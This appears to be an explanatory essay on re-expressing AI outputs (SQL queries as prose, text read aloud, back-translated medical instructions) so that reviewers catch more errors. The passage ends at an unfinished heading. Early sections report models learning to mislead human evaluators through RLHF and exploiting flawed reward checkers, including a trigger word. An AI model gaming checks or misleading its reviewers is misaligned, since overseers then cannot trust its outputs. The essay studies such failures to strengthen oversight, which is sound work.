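# Changing the form of an AI output to expose its errors

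## What changing the form of an output means, and why it might help

Changing the form of an AI output means putting it into another medium, language or notation before someone checks it. A person can listen to a text instead of reading it, or read a prose description of a program instead of its code. A translator can translate a translated text back into its original language. Reasoning can become a graph, a table can become sentences, and a proof can become a formal script that a computer checks line by line. Proofreaders and translators used such methods long before language models existed. They matter for AI oversight because a checker who overlooks a mistake in one form may notice it in another.

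Most checkers review an output in the form the model produced it, reading generated code as code and generated text as text. This is *same-format review*, the baseline that any change of form has to beat.

### Why missed errors matter

When reviewers approve an output, people act on it by merging the code, sending the letter or relying on the figure. In software, checking already lags behind production. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automated code reviewer at OpenAI that handled more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025. They built it because AI systems soon produce more code than people can examine thoroughly.

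Approval also affects how models are trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that human annotators rate positively, a measure that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a flawed proxy, limited by human error and bias. In a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program replaces the annotator. It compares the answer with a key, or runs the generated code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the mistakes such checkers make. A common training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and makes those with higher rewards more likely, including any wrong answers that the checker accepted. In one of the surveyed studies, the checker scored the separate steps of a model's reasoning, and 43%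 of the reward gained in training disappeared when the responses were reworded, which suggests that much of the reward had depended on the wording.

It is less certain how strongly training for human approval produces errors that people miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that evaluators' error rate on a reading-comprehension task rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after such training, and from 40.8% to 48.2% in a second version of the task. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll attributed much of this to faults in the set-up. The software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they fixed the second version and re-ran it without human evaluators, the model's accuracy rose to 72%. They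 still accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

### One database query and four possible outcomes

Suppose a manager asks an AI system for "customers in Ohio or Texas who bought in 2025", and the system writes this query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers
WHERE state = 'OH' OR state = 'TX' AND year = 2025;
```

The condition looks like the request, but SQL evaluates AND before OR. The manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, ranks them in that order, and programmers must add parentheses where the default grouping is wrong. The database therefore groups the condition as `state = 'OH' OR (state = 'TX' AND year = 2025)`, so the year applies only to Texas.

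| Customer | Wanted | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, bought in 2025 | yes | yes |
| Ohio, bought in 2023 | no | yes |
| Texas, bought in 2025 | yes | yes |
| Texas, bought in 2023 | no | no |

No error message appears because SQL compilers detect breaches of grammar, not grammatical queries with the wrong meaning. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) is a collection of 2,018 expert-annotated queries for testing whether other methods can detect such errors. Sybase's database manual illustrates this old problem on a page called *Logical operator precedence*, with a similar query for business or psychology books with an advance above $5,500. The query returns three books with parentheses but six without them, including three business titles with an advance of only $5,000.

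In the customer example, the query is the *original*, which is the output as the model produced it. The *intent* is what the manager wanted, and the *reviewer* decides whether the query meets it. A *translator*, which may be a person, a program or another model, turns the query into a *re-expression*, a version in another form that should mean the same thing. A re-expression is *faithful* if it keeps the meaning of the original, including any mistakes.

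A faithful translator who knows SQL writes "all Ohio customers from any year, plus Texas customers who bought in 2025". This change of form *exposes* the error, because a manager who has never seen SQL can now tell that this is not what they asked for.

The translator could also go word by word and write "customers whose state is Ohio or whose state is Texas and whose year is 2025". This sentence is faithful to the query, but English has no fixed rule for grouping "or" and "and", so the manager will probably group the words the way they intended and miss the error.

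A translator who guesses the query's purpose writes "customers in Ohio or Texas who bought in 2025", which just repeats the request. The manager approves it, and the database goes on returning Ohio customers from earlier years. In *silent repair*, as here, the translator corrects the mistake in the re-expression but not in the query, so the reviewer never sees it. The manager is worse off than with no re-expression, because they now have a reason to trust a wrong query.

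The remaining possibility is an *introduced error*, a mistake that the translator adds. Suppose the model had put parentheses around the two states and the translator overlooked them. The manager would then read that the query returns Ohio customers from any year, and would reject it even though it was right. A translator can also add a mistake when the query is wrong. The reviewer may then reject the query for the wrong reason, and the programmer may look for the error in the wrong line.

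Researchers have tested query explanations on people who do not read code, and have measured silent repair where a model translates code or logic into another form and back. A bug study in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a first idea of how many errors a faithful description can expose. The researchers collected 191 bugs in Python programs by DeepSeek V4 Flash and 203 in programs by Claude Opus 4.7, and translated each program into structured English, mostly by fixed rules. Two experienced programmers then judged whether the fault could be recognised from the English without knowledge of Python's details. They judged that it could for 156 of the DeepSeek bugs (82%) and 169 of the Claude bugs (83%). Most of the others involved details such as the choice of a library function or the meaning of its arguments.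 The English version contains the function's name, but only someone who knows the library can tell that it is the wrong function.

These figures are closer to an upper limit than to the rate at which users would catch bugs, because the two programmers had the test cases and error messages and knew that each program was faulty. Yuan and colleagues used fixed rules because a free summary by a language model loses detail. This matters for silent repair, since a small deviation can disappear before the user can inspect it. They also found that 43.6–46.7% of the recognisable bugs arose because the model had filled a gap in the request with a plausible guess. In those cases only the user could have settled whether the code was right, because the request did not fully state what the user intended.

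### No new information from the original alone

There is a limit on what any translator can achieve, and it comes from information theory. Let $X$ be the original, $T$ the re-expression, and $C$ the fact of whether the original is right. The mutual information

$$I(C;X) = H(C) - H(C \mid X)$$

measures, in bits, how far sight of $X$ reduces the uncertainty $H(C)$ about whether the output is right. The data processing inequality, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) sets out for a source, the data that come from it and any transformation of those data, gives in this case

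$$I(C;T) \le I(C;X).$$

The condition is that the translator works from the original alone. Formally, $C \to X \to T$ must be a Markov chain, meaning that $T$ does not depend on $C$ once $X$ is given, or $P(T \mid X, C) = P(T \mid X)$. The inequality holds whether the translator follows fixed rules or chooses words at random. Its two sides are equal when $T$ keeps all the information $X$ contains about $C$.

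A reviewer usually also knows the request, $R$. The limit still applies as long as the translator has not seen $R$. The re-expression $T$ carries no more information about $C$ than the original $X$ does, $I(C;T \mid R) \le I(C;X \mid R)$, and a reviewer with both versions has exactly as much information about $C$ as one with only the original, $I(C;X,T \mid R) = I(C;X \mid R)$.

Suppose that half of the queries a model writes for the Ohio and Texas request have the parentheses and half lack them. The original query gives a reviewer who knows the request one bit of information about whether the query is right. A faithful prose version also gives one bit, since it differs between the two cases. A translator who always writes "customers in Ohio or Texas who bought in 2025" provides zero bits, because the sentence is the same for right and wrong queries.

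### What a reviewer can use

The inequality applies to an ideal reviewer with unlimited time and skill. To describe real reviewers, we need a distinction from *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987). Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if a reader could construct each from the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, every inference that is quick and easy to draw from one is also quick and easy to draw from the other. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) traces the idea to a dispute among psychologists in the 1970s over whether the mind holds images.

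Larkin and Simon compared computer models of a problem solver given the same physics or geometry problem as either a list of sentences or a diagram. In the geometry problem, the list had 48 elements, so finding any one meant checking 24 on average. A rule of inference that needed about ten elements therefore took about 240 checks. In the diagram, those elements were together at one or two places, so the same rule took 24 or 48 checks. Both versions required four inferences, but the diagram took less work because it required less searching and because the eye picks out patterns with almost no effort.

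These are calculations from a model, not measurements of people. Larkin and Simon also noted that a diagram is useful only to someone who has the procedures for reading it, which is why physics students who lack them see no point in drawing one. The same is true of any notation. Spoken Serbian and Croatian are almost identical, they observed, yet readers used to Serbian's Cyrillic alphabet struggled with Croatian newspapers printed in the Roman alphabet.

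The SQL query and its faithful prose version are informationally equivalent for anyone who knows SQL, but for most people they are far from computationally equivalent. To find the mistake in the query, a reviewer has to recall a precedence rule that isn't written in it, apply the rule, and compare the result with the request. The prose version makes the grouping explicit. A database engineer may spot the missing parentheses at once, so the prose would only give them more to read.

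Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this dependence on the reader into a quantity. They describe an observer by a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the observer is able to apply. Each rule $f$ takes in $X$ and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is the average penalty under the best rule in the set,

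$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](C)\right],$$

and the usable information is the reduction in that uncertainty compared with not seeing $X$ at all:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality holds. For a smaller set, the inequality can fail. Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption. Someone with infinite computing power could recover the plain text from the encrypted message, so the two carry the same information about the message's subject. But a human reader gets almost no usable information from the encrypted version, so decrypting it increases the usable information. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) extends the point to checking AI results in physics,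 where transforming data can reveal structure that an observer with limited computation would otherwise miss.

For the manager, $\mathcal{V}$ contains no rule that leads from the SQL text to the right verdict, so a faithful prose version can raise the usable information from nearly zero to nearly one bit. It adds no usable information for the engineer. The theory does not guarantee a gain, because even a perfectly faithful re-expression can lower the usable information if it is long or in a notation the reviewer reads badly.

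### When the translator knows more than the original contains

The inequality no longer applies if the translator has also read the request, looked into the database or learned the facts of the case. The re-expression can then contain information about correctness that was not in the original. Someone who runs the customer query and reports that the result includes purchases from 2019 has added a fact from the database. The result tables in the Sybase manual also add such facts, and a reader can spot the fault from the $5,000 business books without looking at the query's condition. In a medical letter, a translator with clinical training may notice an impossible dose that the reviewer could not have recognised from the letter. The inequality still applies if the translator only knows SQL, because the rules of the language are the same for right and wrong queries.

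A translator who has read the manager's request is well placed to notice the missing parentheses, but is also the most likely to restate the request instead of translating the query, which hides the error. If they do report the discrepancy, they have acted as a second reviewer, and the credit belongs to what they knew, not to the change of form. A language model may hide the error even if it hasn't seen the request, because its training gives it expectations about what a query with two states and a year is for. An experiment on changes of form therefore has to record what the translator had access to, and a fair comparison gives the same-format reviewer the same extra knowledge.

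### Why catch rate and false-alarm rate belong together

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of right outputs flagged as wrong. A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, and a re-expression that merely makes people suspicious will raise the catch rate without helping them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

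Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured such an effect with language models as reviewers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each task had one correct recommendation and one that broke a single criterion, and the evidence of the breach was always visible. The researchers varied only how the evidence was labelled and how much the recommending system seemed to have checked, from no account of its steps to a detailed walk through every criterion. The catch rate hardly moved, from 99.3% to 100%, so counting only catches would have missed the harm done by the detailed account. In the most susceptible model, the false-alarm rate climbed from 58% to 96%, while two Claude models barely changed.

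Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found a related shift in code review. They paired a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 tasks, so they could measure how often models misjudged each kind. Models that had to explain their verdict and propose a fix misjudged correct programs more often than models that answered only yes or no.

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates a reviewer's ability from their readiness to reject. With catch rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$, the formulas in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) are

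$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The sensitivity $d'$ is higher the better the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion $c$ is more negative the more readily they reject. Suppose a change of form raises the catch rate from 90% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 25%. Sensitivity falls from 2.56 to 2.32 and the criterion from 0 to −0.49, so the reviewer has become more suspicious and slightly worse at the task. Among 1,000 outputs of which 100 are wrong, five more errors come to light and 135 more right outputs go back for needless checking.

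Whether that exchange is worth making depends on the use. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks during training, but they tuned the reviewer that developers see towards few false alarms, because people bypass a tool that wastes their time. Where the verdicts serve as rewards, the difference between the rates decides the direction of learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived this from a mathematical model of GRPO and reproduced it on Python tasks with artificial noise in the rewards. In terms of rejection, their quantity is

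$$J = \text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}.$$

If $J$ is positive, training improves the model. If $J$ is zero, the model drifts, and if $J$ is negative, training strengthens the wrong answers until they dominate. A catch rate of 80% therefore helps if the false-alarm rate is 20%, but does harm if the false-alarm rate is 90%.

The noise in that model is random, but an AI in training can learn which wrong outputs the checker accepts, and it can then do worse than it would with random noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the trigger word "python", and the AI's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. They recommend that researchers report how often a checker accepts wrong outputs and how often it rejects right ones, test the two kinds of error separately, and measure both on the AI's own outputs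 at the start and end of training.

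## Proofreading a text aloud or in another typeface

The simplest way to change a text's form is to read it aloud, print it out or set it in another typeface, all of which leave the words as they were. This seems to leave little room for silently correcting errors or introducing new ones, although speech is a partial exception. If the reviewer catches more mistakes, the cause must be how they read. Psychologists have tested this mostly on students, with errors planted in prose or in tables of data. Their experiments did not use AI-written text, but proofreading a chatbot's letter is much the same task.

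### Why predictable words hide errors

Fluent readers use context to anticipate what comes next. If a sentence would make sense with a letter changed or a word added, the writer probably meant that version, and readers often understand it that way without noticing the error.

Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, measured how much a word's predictability affects proofreading. They adapted the Wikipedia article on Al Gore into a 14-page text and planted 40 misspellings, 10 repeated words and 10 missing words. Each misspelling replaced one vowel and left the pronunciation unchanged, as in "systim". Some students read "the solar systim", where "solar" makes the next word easy to predict, and others read the less predictable "cosmos systim". The researchers had first shown each sentence to ten other people with the word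 left out. At least five had to guess it correctly for the predictable version, and at most one for the other.

The 71 students in the first experiment read for both errors and content. They caught about 86% of the misspellings in words that were hard to predict and about 80% in predictable ones. On average, they wrongly flagged only 2.7 correctly spelled words over the whole text. They caught only 48% of repeated words and 52% of missing words.

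Harris and Perfetti then gave the same text to two new groups with different instructions. Students told to concentrate on errors caught 84% of the misspellings, hardly more than the first group's 83%. Students told to read for comprehension, and to circle any errors they happened to notice, caught 71% of the misspellings and about a third of the repeated and missing words. The reader's purpose therefore made about twice as much difference as predictability. The comprehension group also wrongly marked fewer correct words as errors, 1.7 on average, so some of the drop may be because they were less willing to mark anything.

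Both effects probably matter when people review AI outputs. A language model builds its text from words that are probable in their context, which tends to make the text easy to predict. And someone who asks a chatbot a question usually reads the reply to learn the answer, like the students who read for comprehension.

### Familiar text and one's own text

Levy (1983), in *Proofreading familiar text*, found that within a limited time, people detected more spelling errors in passages they had read before than in new ones. If prediction hides errors, the familiar passages should have been especially hard to proofread. Levy and Begin (1984), in a sequel with the same main title, removed a possible flaw in the first design and found that readers were still both faster and more accurate with familiar passages. The readers continued to look at the letters and follow the meaning. Levy and Begin concluded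 that readers processed a known text more efficiently, which left them more attention for the errors.

Writers complain that they cannot see their own mistakes. In two experiments from 1993, students wrote an essay on student life for 30 minutes and later looked for errors such as "student like" for "student life". Some proofread their own essay, while others proofread a stranger's essay that was either new to them or familiar from an error-free copy. After a 20-minute break, students caught the fewest errors in their own essays and the most in a stranger's essay they already knew. The second experiment, with a two-week gap, suggested that students missed errors in their own text because they were extremely familiar with it, not because they had written it. The effect may be weak. When psychologists tested it again in 2022 and recorded eye movements, the disadvantage for students' own text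 was not statistically significant, even after they had studied the text to make it more familiar.

Other evidence is just as divided. Harris and Perfetti describe a 2012 experiment by Pilotti and Chodorow in which familiarity with a text made errors harder to find. Pilotti and Chodorow suspected that their result conflicted with Levy's because the materials differed. Levy's participants proofread whole essays, while theirs studied whole essays but proofread separate sentences from them. In earlier work by Pilotti and colleagues, people noticed more misspellings in a passage they had typed out, but not in one they had composed. Typing draws attention to the letters, while composing draws it to the meaning, so what readers remember of a text may matter more than how well they know it.

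For AI outputs, these results give no reason to avoid a second reading. A reviewer who did not write the text is closer to Levy's readers than to a student with their own essay, although someone who has revised a report with a chatbot through ten drafts may be closer to the student. (AI models that judge text have a preference for familiar wording too, which matters when someone rewords answers before a model judges them.)

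### Reading aloud and Sans Forgetica

Reading aloud and using an awkward typeface are both supposed to slow readers down so that they look at the words instead of guessing them. *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)* (Cushing and Bodner, 2022) compared both methods with ordinary silent reading. Sans Forgetica has slanted, broken letters, which its designers hoped would help people remember what they read by making them put in more effort.

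Nebel's *When Revising, Read Out Loud* describes the second of Cushing and Bodner's two experiments. All participants proofread some passages silently, some aloud and some in Sans Forgetica, a typeface that is difficult to read. Each passage contained one to five errors, and Cushing and Bodner chose mistakes of grammar and word choice that a standard spelling and grammar checker is less likely to find. Participants did far better when they read aloud than in either of the other conditions, and Sans Forgetica did not help them.

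Before the task, participants expected silent reading and reading aloud to work equally well, and afterwards they still rated the two the same. A reviewer who tries reading aloud for a week may well give it up as a waste of time, even though it works. Nebel does not report how often participants marked correct text as wrong, so part of the gain may have come from a greater readiness to mark something.

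It is also unclear why reading aloud should help. A speaker has to produce each word in turn, which makes it harder to skip one. Attention may also play a part. According to *The way we encounter reading material influences how frequently we mind wander*, people reported the least mind wandering when they read aloud, more when they read silently and the most when they listened to someone else read. Listeners also remembered the text worst. But the article also mentions an experiment by Franklin and colleagues in which people's minds wandered more when they read aloud than silently, so attention is at best part of the explanation.

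Cushing and Bodner's participants spoke while they looked at the page, but someone listening to software read an AI's text has only the sound, which hides some mistakes. "Systim" sounds exactly like "system", and "too" sounds like "to". Mouthaan and Vitello (2022), in *What impacts success in proofreading?*, report that swaps like "too" for "to" are already among the harder errors to find by eye. However, software will repeat a doubled word and leave out a missing one, while a person who reads aloud may say what they expect to see. Text-to-speech could therefore help with these two kinds of error, which Harris and Perfetti's students missed about half the time, but Cushing and Bodner's experiment does not test this.

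### Typefaces, layout and screens

Other research on typefaces also found that difficulty alone does not improve proofreading. For *The impact of font on typo detection*, Heffernan, Wolfe and Kosovicheva (2025) had nine participants search blocks of random words for a typing error, which was present half the time. The words appeared in Arial or in a narrow typeface with strong contrast between thick and thin strokes. The narrow typeface slowed people down without changing their overall accuracy. Two swapped letters were the hardest error to find, and the narrow typeface made them even harder to find.

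Nine people are too few to rule out a small benefit. Readers also cannot predict random words, so the experiment cannot show whether an awkward typeface stops people from guessing. Readers could guess words in Cushing and Bodner's passages, but Sans Forgetica did not help there either. The typeface has also done little to improve memory, its original purpose. *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* lists thirteen earlier studies, which found mixed results for memory of single words and no benefit for memory or comprehension of longer passages.

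A typeface can, however, change how readily people mark text as wrong. *Proof-reading Monospaced and Proportionally-spaced Typefaces* compared text in typewriter faces, where every letter takes up the same width, with normally typeset text. Proofreading accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, and it suffered only in a third version with irregular spacing. But readers marked more false errors in the typewritten text, and judges who later rated the texts thought it needed more revision. People treated the typewritten version as a draft because it looked like one. In signal detection terms, the typewriter face lowered readers' criterion for marking errors without improving their sensitivity. The same effect could work in reverse when a chatbot's answer has a clean layout with headings, since readers may be slower to object to something that looks finished.

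Mouthaan and Vitello reviewed the research on text features for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which has to keep errors out of its exam papers. They found fairly consistent evidence that larger letters help, up to a point, and that line spacing wider than single does too. On screen, left-aligned text is preferable to justified text. Very long or very short lines can disrupt reading. They found little evidence that typeface has an effect, and people don't necessarily perform best with the typefaces they prefer. Much of this evidence comes from research on how easily people read, because few experiments have measured proofreading itself. The advice amounts to making a text comfortable to read, whereas Sans Forgetica was designed to make reading harder.

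A companion review with the same main title, *What impacts success in proofreading?* (Vitello, 2022), examined the common advice to print a text before checking it. Vitello found 13 articles with 26 experiments that compared proofreading on paper and on screen. Significant differences usually favoured paper, but more of the experiments found none. All the cases in which people were slower on screen date from the 1980s and 1990s, when screens were much worse. Accuracy results have been inconsistent in every decade, and nobody has convincingly identified the conditions under which paper is better. Only seven of the experiments appeared after 2000, and most participants were university students who called out errors as they found them. Vitello concluded that the evidence does not support paper as the default. As with reading aloud, people's impressions of the two media did not always match their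 performance.

### Slips on the surface and false claims

The kind of error matters more than the typeface or the medium. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* summarises earlier experiments in which people found misspellings more easily than mistakes of grammar or meaning. A misspelling involves only one word, and a practised reader recognises it almost automatically, even in a noisy room. The reader has to keep several words or sentences in mind to notice a wrong verb or a contradiction, and noise makes this harder. Reading aloud helps with some of these harder errors, since Cushing and Bodner's passages contained errors of grammar and word choice.

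Anyone who knows the language and follows the passage can spot all of these mistakes from the page alone. But the sentence "The Treaty of Versailles was signed in June 1920" is grammatical and reads smoothly, even though the treaty was signed in June 1919. Reading aloud might help an inattentive reader who knows the date catch the mistake. Neither reading aloud nor changing the typeface will help a reader who doesn't know the date, because a change of form adds no information about the treaty. Language models make many errors like this and few spelling mistakes, so proofreading methods are best at finding the errors that AI outputs contain least often.

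There is also little reason to expect reading aloud to expose a weak argument. In four experiments, people read passages from comprehension tests either aloud or silently and then answered questions. Reading aloud consistently improved answers to questions about what the passage said, but not to questions that tested understanding.

Reading some outputs aloud hides their errors. Most people do not pronounce parentheses, so they would read the condition in the Ohio and Texas query as "state equals Ohio or state equals Texas and year equals 2025" whether the query was right or wrong.

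### Checking data against the source

A wrong number in a table is also well-formed. If someone types 73 instead of 37, rereading the file won't reveal the error unless the value is impossible. But people who check data entry have an advantage over the reader of the sentence about Versailles, because they can find the intended value on the sheet each number came from.

Such errors are rare but can be serious. *Quantifying data entry errors* describes a 2022 Lithuanian school survey in which 27 clerks typed 6,730 questionnaires into a spreadsheet twice, making 3.9 errors per 1,000 entries. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, point out that a single error can turn a moderate correlation into zero. The low error rate also means that false alarms can outnumber errors. At 3.9 per 1,000, a file with 10,000 entries contains 39 errors, and a checker who flags just 0.5% of the correct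 entries will raise about 50 false alarms.

The usual ways to check typed data are to compare the file with the original sheets by eye, to have a partner read the data aloud, or to type everything a second time. With the last method, called *double entry*, the computer reports where the two versions differ, as *Check it* (2011) explains. In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned participants to the three methods. Reading aloud and double entry both removed significantly more errors than checking by eye, which left 14 times as many in the data. Johnson and colleagues advised researchers to stop checking by eye.

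That conclusion rested on a small sample, and a larger experiment did not confirm the part about reading aloud. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in the entries from 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. They added a fourth method, reading the data aloud alone. Double entry was clearly the most accurate. Reading aloud alone was faster than double entry and often much more accurate than reading aloud with a partner, but it beat checking by eye for only one type of data. Barchard and colleagues now recommend reading aloud alone or checking by eye for people who have no time for double entry.

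The poor result for partners fits the difference between speaking and listening, since the person looking at the file hears the sheet's contents rather than reading them aloud. Reading aloud also seems to help less with numbers than with prose, because a wrong word sounds out of place in a sentence, whereas 73 sounds no stranger than 37.

In *Subjective Evaluation of Data Checking Techniques*, 48 students recognised the value of double entry, rating it more accurate and more reliable than the alternatives. Cushing and Bodner's readers did not recognise the value of reading aloud, perhaps because a computer shows typists every mismatch, but nobody tells proofreaders which errors they missed.

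Whenever students who used double entry made mistakes, they had matched the two sets of entries to each other instead of to the data sheet, sometimes by introducing new errors. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person settle the mismatches by checking the sheet. Even then, the computer can only flag entries that differ. If a typist misreads the same handwritten 1 as a 7 both times, the entries agree and nobody rechecks the sheet.

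## Back-translation for doctors who cannot read the translation

A doctor who has English instructions translated into Chinese for a patient often cannot read the Chinese, and so cannot proofread it. The usual remedy is *back-translation*, in which a person or program translates the Chinese back into English and the doctor compares the two English texts. The two texts should mean the same after this *round trip* from English to Chinese to English. Here the Chinese text is the original, because it is the output that needs checking, and the back-translation is the re-expression. The English instructions, which translators call the *source*, state the intent.

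### A check for questionnaires

In back-translation, one bilingual translates a text, and another, who has not seen the original, translates the result back. If the back-translation matches the original, the translation is probably sound. Researchers who run one survey in several countries have relied on this method for more than fifty years. *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970) popularized it. For that study, 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam translated or back-translated six essays in ten languages.

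Brislin knew that a back-translation could match the source even when the translation was flawed. Two translators may share a habit, such as always exchanging "friend" and "amigo", although the words are not quite equivalent. A capable back-translator may make sense of a bad translation and silently repair it. Or the translation may copy the grammar of the source, which makes it easy to translate back but awkward for the people who have to answer the questions.

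By 2005, free translation websites had also made the round trip a popular way to test machine translation. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, objected that it mixes the errors of both directions. One website turned "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat" and then back into perfect English, so the round trip hid the error. The same website translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into acceptable Italian, which came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". The error arose in the translation back into English, but someone who knows no Italian would blame the Italian translation. Machine round trips on code have the same weakness.

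Somers tested whether such cases average out over a longer text by running four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free systems. A standard score called BLEU measured how many words and phrases each translation shared with a human version, and how many each back-translation shared with the source. The two scores were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.04. On another word-matching score the correlation was 0.61, which Somers still considered far too weak to be useful. Back-translations often scored higher than the translations they came from, especially when the translation was bad. When a system could not analyse a sentence, it translated it word for word, and translating the result back word for word produced much the same words as the source.

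Somers admitted that both scores reward matching words even if the sentence makes no sense, and wanted human judges to repeat the test. Translation systems have also changed a lot since then and now seldom fall back on translating word by word, but a system that turns clumsy Chinese into fluent English can hide an error just as well.

### Back-translation against people who read both languages

Survey researchers can also give a translation to a committee that reads both languages. *Cross-cultural adaption of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire* (Epstein, Osborne and colleagues, 2015) compared four French translations of an English health questionnaire, produced using a committee, back-translation, both or neither. Fifteen bilingual people compared the translations with the English and ranked the committee's versions best. Back-translation made only a moderate difference. But when more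 than 4,000 patients filled in the questionnaire, their answers had similar statistical properties across all four versions.

An experiment with German versions of international survey questions had a similar outcome. The first translations contained 29 problems. Team review removed all of them, while back-translation left 22. The researchers then tested 15 of the questions in a web survey. Five produced significantly different answers in the two versions, but a leftover error was clearly the reason in only one case.

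Back-translation also raises false alarms. *Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017) compared the back-translation reports of a 2012 European survey with the judgments of native speakers who read the translations themselves. The reports identified some real problems, but they also flagged quite a number of sound translations and missed many faulty ones. When other people repeated the comparison of source and back-translation, they did not consistently flag the same passages.

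Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give an example of each outcome. "Campaigning" by charities came back as "election campaigning", which exposed a wrong German word. "Downhearted and depressed" came back as "low and depressed", which hid the German translation's use of "depressiv", a word for clinical depression. "A club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation", which looked like an error although the translation was fine.

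Despite such results, *Reviewing back translation reports of questionnaires* (Kulis, Whittaker and colleagues, 2017) reports that the organisations that translate patient questionnaires still agree that reviewing a back-translation is an important step. They use it as one check among several. The trials compared back-translation with competent review of the translation itself, and a survey team that can find bilingual colleagues should clearly use them. But a doctor in an emergency department at night may have nobody who reads Chinese, and without back-translation would have to guess or rely on another machine.

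### Sixty-five physicians and 28 sentences

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of help in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. They used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences into Chinese. The sentences came from six real discharge instructions, the notes that tell emergency patients about their diagnosis, medicines and follow-up appointments. Three physicians who read both languages judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and rated the clinical risk of each from insignificant to life-threatening.

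The participants were 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. For each of the 28 sentences, they saw the English and the Chinese, decided whether they would give the Chinese to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They first judged all the sentences without help. Then 35 of the physicians judged the same sentences again with a back-translation by Google Translate, and the other 30 did so with an automatic quality label.

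The label came from a quality estimation model, which predicts how a person would rate a translation. It rated each translation for the physicians as consistent with the source, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some of it. The model reads both the English and the Chinese, so its label is a second assessment of the translation, not a change of form. But the model gave the best label to four of the 13 inadequate translations and to two of the nine that carried at least a moderate clinical risk.

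The main measure was *confidence-weighted accuracy* (CWA). For a physician who makes $N$ decisions,

$$\mathrm{CWA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\frac{c_i}{5},$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in decision $i$, and $s_i$ is $+1$ if the decision is right and $-1$ if it is wrong. A right decision made with full confidence adds 1 to the sum, and a wrong one subtracts 1. With a confidence of 2, the same decisions would add or subtract only 0.4. A physician who is right half the time, and equally confident throughout, scores zero. Multiplied by 100, the scores run from −100 to 100.

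With the quality label, the average rose from 11.2 to 19.6, a significant improvement. With the back-translation it barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.6, so by this measure alone, back-translation did not help.

The results for single sentences look completely different. Mehandru and colleagues published them for seven sentences.

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | Right with back-translation | Right with quality label |
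|---|---|---|---|
| Fainting caused by a vasovagal response | moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Drinking enough fluids | moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoiding certain painkillers | mild | 31% | 23% |
| Surgeons drained the knee | high | 91% | 37% |
| No alcohol or driving with Norco, a painkiller | moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Epilepsy drugs | life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics and their doses | high | 94% | 53% |

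On the six sentences with at least moderate risk, physicians made the right decision 87% of the time with the back-translation and 46% with the label. In the epilepsy sentence, doctors had prescribed a week of clonazepam as a "bridge", meaning a temporary course. The Chinese translation read something like "Clonazepam-am-bridge" and gave the diagnosis as "seizure of seizure". Even with the quality model's warning that the translation had lost significant parts of the meaning, one in five physicians would have handed it to the patient. With the back-translation, only one of the 35 would have.

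### How both results can be true

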